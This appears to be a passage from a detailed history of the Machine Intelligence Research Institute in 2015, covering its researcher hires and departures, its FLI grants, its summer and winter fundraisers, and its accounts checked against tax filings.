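In its winter fundraising post in December, MIRI told donors that its fundraisers, workshops and fellows programme had "already led directly to several new researcher hires". Bourgon later credited the summer workshops and fellows programme with two job offers, to Garrabrant and to Mihály Bárász, and only Garrabrant started in 2015. MIRI's claim may not be wrong, since it also covers fundraisers, and money helps with every hire. But it makes the workshops and fellows programme sound more productive than they had been by then.

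The dates support Bourgon's account. LaVictoire joined before the summer workshops began, and Taylor had accepted her job by the time the second one was ending. According to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), two researchers, almost certainly Taylor and Critch, had signed on by 16 July to start in late summer. The fellows programme was then only a week old. Even Garrabrant had already worked with MIRI, as a visiting researcher in 2014. The workshops may have helped persuade both him and MIRI, but the records don't show whether MIRI would have hired him without them.

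MIRI (2017) announced four new full-time researchers in July 2017: Marcello Herreshoff, Eisenstat, Benson-Tilsen and Demski. Benson-Tilsen and Demski had been paid associates in 2015, and Eisenstat had worked on the workshop conjecture. Counting only the people who started in 2015 therefore understates the success of that year's recruiting.

The total of 36 MIRIx events in 2015 is harder to interpret because an evening of reading and dinner counts the same as a research workshop lasting several days. If the number of groups stayed near 14, MIRI sponsored fewer than three events per group on average, so most groups probably either met rarely or met without its money. Bourgon gives no attendance figures for the year, and Muehlhauser's earlier figure of about 85 attendees does not show how many kept coming.

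When asked in June how MIRI measured its success, Soares listed papers, forum posts, conferences, associates, workshop attendees and the size of the research team, among other things. He also listed progress on the core technical problems, but called it "a very fuzzy metric" and said this was why the more concrete numbers mattered. That is a sensible reason to track them, but MIRI could have improved on almost every item in his list without getting closer to solving the problems.

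### Plans that slipped

In September 2015 MIRI told subscribers that it was hiring both Bárász and Garrabrant full-time later that year. Garrabrant arrived in December, according to the newsletter that the Future of Life Institute reposted that month. Bárász was due to start in November but postponed because of unexpected personal circumstances, and MIRI then expected him in 2016. In July 2016 Bourgon wrote that Bárász would join at a future date, and in October, when MIRI (2016) took questions from the public, Bourgon still listed him as signed on. Bárász was not among the four new researchers MIRI announced in July 2017.

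The office move planned for October was also at least a month late. On 1 December MIRI told donors that it would move "this month", and McCaleb and Bensinger reported the move in January. MIRI had meanwhile hired Andrew Lapinski-Barker as office manager, a post it had advertised in July.

Three larger staffing plans from that summer also changed. MIRI had wanted a core research team of about ten but ended the year with six. Bourgon was pleased with that number, given the new associates and interns, and said MIRI had focused less on growth in early 2016 so that the new staff could settle in. MIRI had also hoped to hire one or two full-time type theorists, but by July 2016 it had only advertised the job, and Gallagher was doing the work as an intern. It had planned to pay a few professors to visit for a summer, but instead brought in more than fifty researchers for short stays during the 2016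 talks.

### Where they went

Two of the four researchers who joined in 2015, LaVictoire and Taylor, stayed for about two years, and MIRI announced in July 2017 that they had left. Critch's departure is harder to date. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) still included news of his talks, and the notice *CHCAI/MIRI research internship in AI safety* listed him under both MIRI and CHCAI, a Berkeley research centre for AI safety.

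Garrabrant stayed until 2024, when MIRI closed its agent foundations team. MIRI (2024) wrote that its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or sponsoring it as an independent group, but decided to part ways with it. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in August that he had been out of work for a little over a month. MIRI discontinued the MIRIx programme the same year.

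Soares ran MIRI for eight years. In 2023, as MIRI turned to public communication, he became its president, a post he still holds, and Bourgon took over as chief executive. MIRI said the change partly recognised that Soares already worked on strategy and research while Bourgon handled much of the daily management.

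## The summer and winter fundraisers

MIRI began 2015 by finishing a matching fundraiser, in which a large donor matches other people's donations dollar for dollar, up to a limit. In the January issue, Muehlhauser put the total at $200,000. According to MIRI's *2014 winter matching challenge* (2014), 83 donors gave $100,000 and Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, matched it. Thiel had also pledged another $150,000 unconditionally, bringing his total commitment to $250,000. A few months earlier, 116 donors had met a $200,000 match offered by several large donors, according to MIRI's *2014 summer matching challenge* (2014).

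### Grants from the Future of Life Institute

The next large sum came from FLI's grants programme, which Elon Musk had paid for. In the July issue Bensinger reported four awards:

- $250,000 over three years for MIRI's own research agenda, to pay for three workshops and several researcher-years of work.
- $49,310 for AI Impacts, Katja Grace's project on forecasting and strategy.
- $227,212 to Owain Evans of FHI, working with Jessica Taylor, for algorithms that learn what people want from behaviour that is often irrational.
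- $36,750 to Ramana Kumar at Cambridge, working with Benya Fallenstein, to study self-reference in HOL.

The four grants total $563,272. In the annual review, Malo Bourgon explained that MIRI was administering three of them and had only taken part in the fourth, Evans's. The three it administered total $336,060. MIRI received about half of that, $166,943, in 2015, and Bourgon expected roughly $80,000 in each of the next two years.

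### Why MIRI dropped matching

In its 1 July post announcing the grants, MIRI said that its summer fundraiser would not use matching. GiveWell and Ben Kuhn, who writes about effective altruism, had doubted that matching fundraisers work. MIRI agreed with part of the criticism and admitted that most of its large donors were "happy to donate regardless of whether we raise matching funds".

That admission matters to small donors because someone who gives $100 to a matching drive expects MIRI to end up with $200 more than it would otherwise have had. If the large donor would have given the money anyway, MIRI ends up with only $100 more. MIRI said "most", which leaves open whether Thiel would have kept his $100,000 if the winter drive had failed.

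MIRI's other reason was that matching drew attention to the dealings between small and large donors and away from what MIRI would do with the money. MIRI acknowledged that matching had worked well for it in the past by exciting donors and giving them a deadline. The new format kept the deadline but replaced the single goal with several targets, each with its own plan.

### The summer fundraiser

The drive opened in mid-July and ran for six weeks. MIRI set five targets:

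| Target | MIRI's name for it | What the money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | Continued growth | All current work, a twelve-month runway, and one to three researchers beyond the two about to start |
| $500,000 | Accelerated growth | A core team of about ten researchers, plus side projects such as hiring one or two type theorists |
| $1.5 million | Taking MIRI to the next level | A "research steward" to spend significant time recruiting top mathematicians worldwide, better job offers, and more specialists |
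| $3 million | Bolstering our fundamentals | Stronger basic operations, specialised conferences, programming tournaments, and the start of a longer runway |
| $6 million | A new MIRI | Further research teams with very different approaches to alignment |

According to MIRI's *Targets 1 and 2* (2015), the institute could already afford the two researchers due to start that summer and would then have about a year of runway (the time it could keep operating on the money it already had). Meeting the first target would let it hire more people without shortening that runway.

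The type theory project at the second target was a practical attempt at Vingean reflection. To study programs that reason about similar programs, MIRI wanted a language in which one program could check another written in the same language. As far as MIRI knew, nobody had yet fully achieved this for Agda, a language for writing both programs and proofs. MIRI gave the example of an operating system component that verifies other software and could check that it was safe to replace itself with a more powerful verifier.

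MIRI passed its first target with four weeks to go and its second before the final week. In the September issue, MIRI reported a total of $629,123 from 258 donors. The closing note on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with MIRI's supporters, lists $631,957 from 263 donors. The increase probably reflects gifts that MIRI counted late, since the number of donors also rose. Bourgon's figure the next summer was $54 higher, at $632,011.

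MIRI also wrote in the September issue that $129,123 would go towards the third target. It was still more than $850,000 short of that target.

Even so, this was MIRI's largest fundraiser up to then, by more than $200,000. The average gift was about $2,400. According to *MIRI's 2015 Winter Fundraiser*, many more people gave between $5,000 and $50,000 than in earlier drives. Donors who commented on LessWrong reported gifts from $10 to $25,000. The donor who gave $25,000 reported another $6,000 from their employer.

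Some matching remained. MIRI counted employers' matches towards the total, and one donor, posting as DeevGrape, offered to match the next five gifts of exactly $1,001. DeevGrape wrote that the money was unlikely to go to MIRI soon without the match, and hoped this would satisfy the sceptics. Other donors took up all five matches.

Bourgon considered the new format a success. The drive shows that MIRI could raise a record sum without a large match. It is much weaker evidence that the format itself brought in more money, because it followed a year in which *Superintelligence*, the Puerto Rico conference and Musk's gift had all drawn attention to AI risk. One donor gave $540 "so we can hit the type-theory goal", the kind of response MIRI hoped for, but a single comment is little evidence of the format's overall effect.

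### What readers asked

Most of the comments on LessWrong announced gifts, and thanks followed. The main questions came from Wei Dai, who asked what the second research approach at the $6 million level would be. Soares replied that MIRI had several candidates and had not chosen between them. One was Paul Christiano's idea of reducing the alignment problem to making reliable predictions about human behaviour. Another was to pick projects that would excite people already working in AI or computer security, and so build stronger links with academia. Soares ruled out work on other routes to advanced intelligence, such as copying a human brain in software, as outside MIRI's remit.

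He then asked which approaches Wei Dai thought most promising. Wei Dai expected artificial neural networks to become the first general AI. Several teams with FLI grants were trying to make such networks safer, but Wei Dai thought nobody was asking what would happen once one became very powerful without quite sharing human values. Wei Dai wanted a team to work on that question. The technical advisers in the 2016 outside review had a similar doubt about MIRI's agenda.

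Wei Dai also asked whether the field might lose Musk, its most generous funder. According to a report of a panel at a machine learning conference, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had changed Musk's mind about the threat from AI. Soares, MIRI's director, had not been at the panel and advised against reading much into the report. His best guess was that Hassabis had persuaded Musk that exaggerating the danger could do harm. He added that he was in touch with both men and was not worried about Musk losing interest. By January, Musk and Sam Altman had brought researchers together to form OpenAI, which Bensinger described in the newsletter as a new $1 billion nonprofit.

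### The winter fundraiser

The winter drive ran through December, again without a planned match. It had four targets:

| Target | MIRI's name for it | What the money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | Holding steady | All current work, with no loss of runway in early 2016 |
| $450,000 | Maintaining MIRI's growth rate | Confidence that MIRI could sustain its growth plans, more academic outreach, and perhaps no summer fundraiser in 2016 |
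| $1 million | Bigger plans, faster growth | Much more recruiting and new research projects |
| $6 million | A new MIRI | Work on alternative approaches to alignment |

MIRI planned to spend about $1,825,000 over the next twelve months, leaving aside money earmarked for AI Impacts:

- $700,000 on pay and benefits for existing research staff and contracted researchers, including the associates.
- $150,000 on new research staff.
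- $475,000 on pay and benefits for administrators. This included Soares.
- $250,000 on the costs of doing business, of which office rent took slightly more than $100,000.
- $250,000 on workshops, fellows programmes, MIRIx and other research events.

FLI grants would cover about $100,000 of this in 2016. MIRI told donors that it had generally raised and spent about $1 million a year in the past, so the new budget required far more than its usual income.

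In the January 2016 issue, preserved in the Future of Life Institute's *Why MIRI matters and other MIRI news* (2016), Bensinger reported that 176 people had given $351,411, "including some surprise matching donors". He did not name the matching donors or say how much they had matched. MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) gives nearly the same figures, $351,298 from 175 donors. By either count, MIRI easily met its first target and missed its second by about $99,000.

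Bourgon's figure in the annual review is $328,148, which is $23,263 less than the newsletter's, and he gave no reason for the difference. His general warning about small corrections to the contributions data does little to explain it, because the difference is nearly 7% of the total. The summer figure changed by only $54 after the drive closed. A promised gift may have failed to arrive, or MIRI may have moved some gifts to another category, but these are guesses. The lower figure still falls between the first and second targets.

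In its January post, MIRI also announced a $75,000 grant from the Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, won jointly with Stuart Russell. Most of the money would pay for a new researcher at UC Berkeley to study corrigibility with Russell and Patrick LaVictoire, so the grant would add little to MIRI's own budget.

### The accounts for 2015

Bourgon put total contributions for 2015 at $1,584,109, up 28% from 2014. By his figures, the two fundraisers brought in $960,159, or about 61% of that. The total also includes the FLI money and a one-time gift of $219,000 from an anonymous donor.

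In January MIRI had estimated the year's income from grants and contributions at about $1.3 million. The anonymous gift probably explains most of the gap. Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a line-by-line copy of MIRI's 2015 tax filing, lists exactly $219,000 in pledges and grants that MIRI had not yet received at the end of the year. MIRI had switched to accrual accounting in 2014, so it counted gifts when donors committed to them, not when the money arrived. A quick estimate in January could easily have left out a gift that MIRI had not yet received.

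The filing supports the annual total, listing contributions of $1,584,114, five dollars more than Bourgon's figure. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which collects each year's filings, gives $1,237,556 for 2014, so the rise was indeed 28%. This is a useful check because an organisation has legal reasons to get a tax filing right, but the numbers still come from MIRI's own books. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an outside accountant's review for 2015 and full audits, which are more thorough, only from 2016. The filing doesn't separate the fundraisers, so it cannot settle the winter discrepancy.

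Spending grew much faster than contributions, rising 74% from $947,787 to $1,652,563 and leaving a surplus of $6,794. MIRI spent $309,926 on conferences and meetings, which fits a year with so many workshops. It also spent $171,459 on legal fees, but the filing data don't include a reason for them. MIRI's new budget was only about 10% above its actual spending in 2015. In 2016 it spent $1,764,736, slightly less than planned.

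The filing also supports what MIRI told donors about its runway. At the end of 2015 it held about $2.2 million in cash and investments, enough for a little over fourteen months at its new rate of spending. Donors had restricted some of its funds to particular purposes, and its unrestricted net assets were $1,830,040, almost exactly one year's budget.

### How solid the support was

The 28% growth came from new funders. Contributions from returning funders fell, partly because Thiel stopped supporting MIRI in 2015, for reasons Bourgon did not give. The other cause was the size of Jed McCaleb's earlier gifts, $526,316 in 2013 and $104,822 in 2014, which Bourgon treated as a one-time exception.

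Without the anonymous gift, contributions would have grown by about 10%. Without the FLI grants as well, they would have been about 3% lower than in 2014. That comparison is a little harsh because the 2014 total included McCaleb's gift, and excluding that too gives growth of about 6%. MIRI's ordinary support was therefore holding up and perhaps growing slowly, which is a respectable result in the year it lost Thiel, though well below the headline figure.

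A few hundred people paid for MIRI's work, some of them generously, but we can't tell from the totals whether the research was good. Most donors were not in a position to check the proofs, and MIRI wrote more than a dozen posts during the summer drive to explain its plans to them. FLI's awards are slightly better evidence because MIRI had to compete for them, but reviewers in a grant competition judge proposals before the work is done. A funder may also give for other reasons, as Open Philanthropy did in 2016 "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research".

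The support lasted. MIRI had said in January 2016 that it would need close to $2 million a year by mid-2017, and it received $2,277,661 in contributions in 2016, the year of Open Philanthropy's grant. That year's main fundraiser raised $589,248 from 251 donors, close to the previous summer's result but about $160,000 short of its goal. Gifts in November and December made up the difference. MIRI's most recent fundraiser, in December 2025, raised about $1.8 million from roughly 350 donors and another $1.6 million in matching funds, against a target of $6 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).
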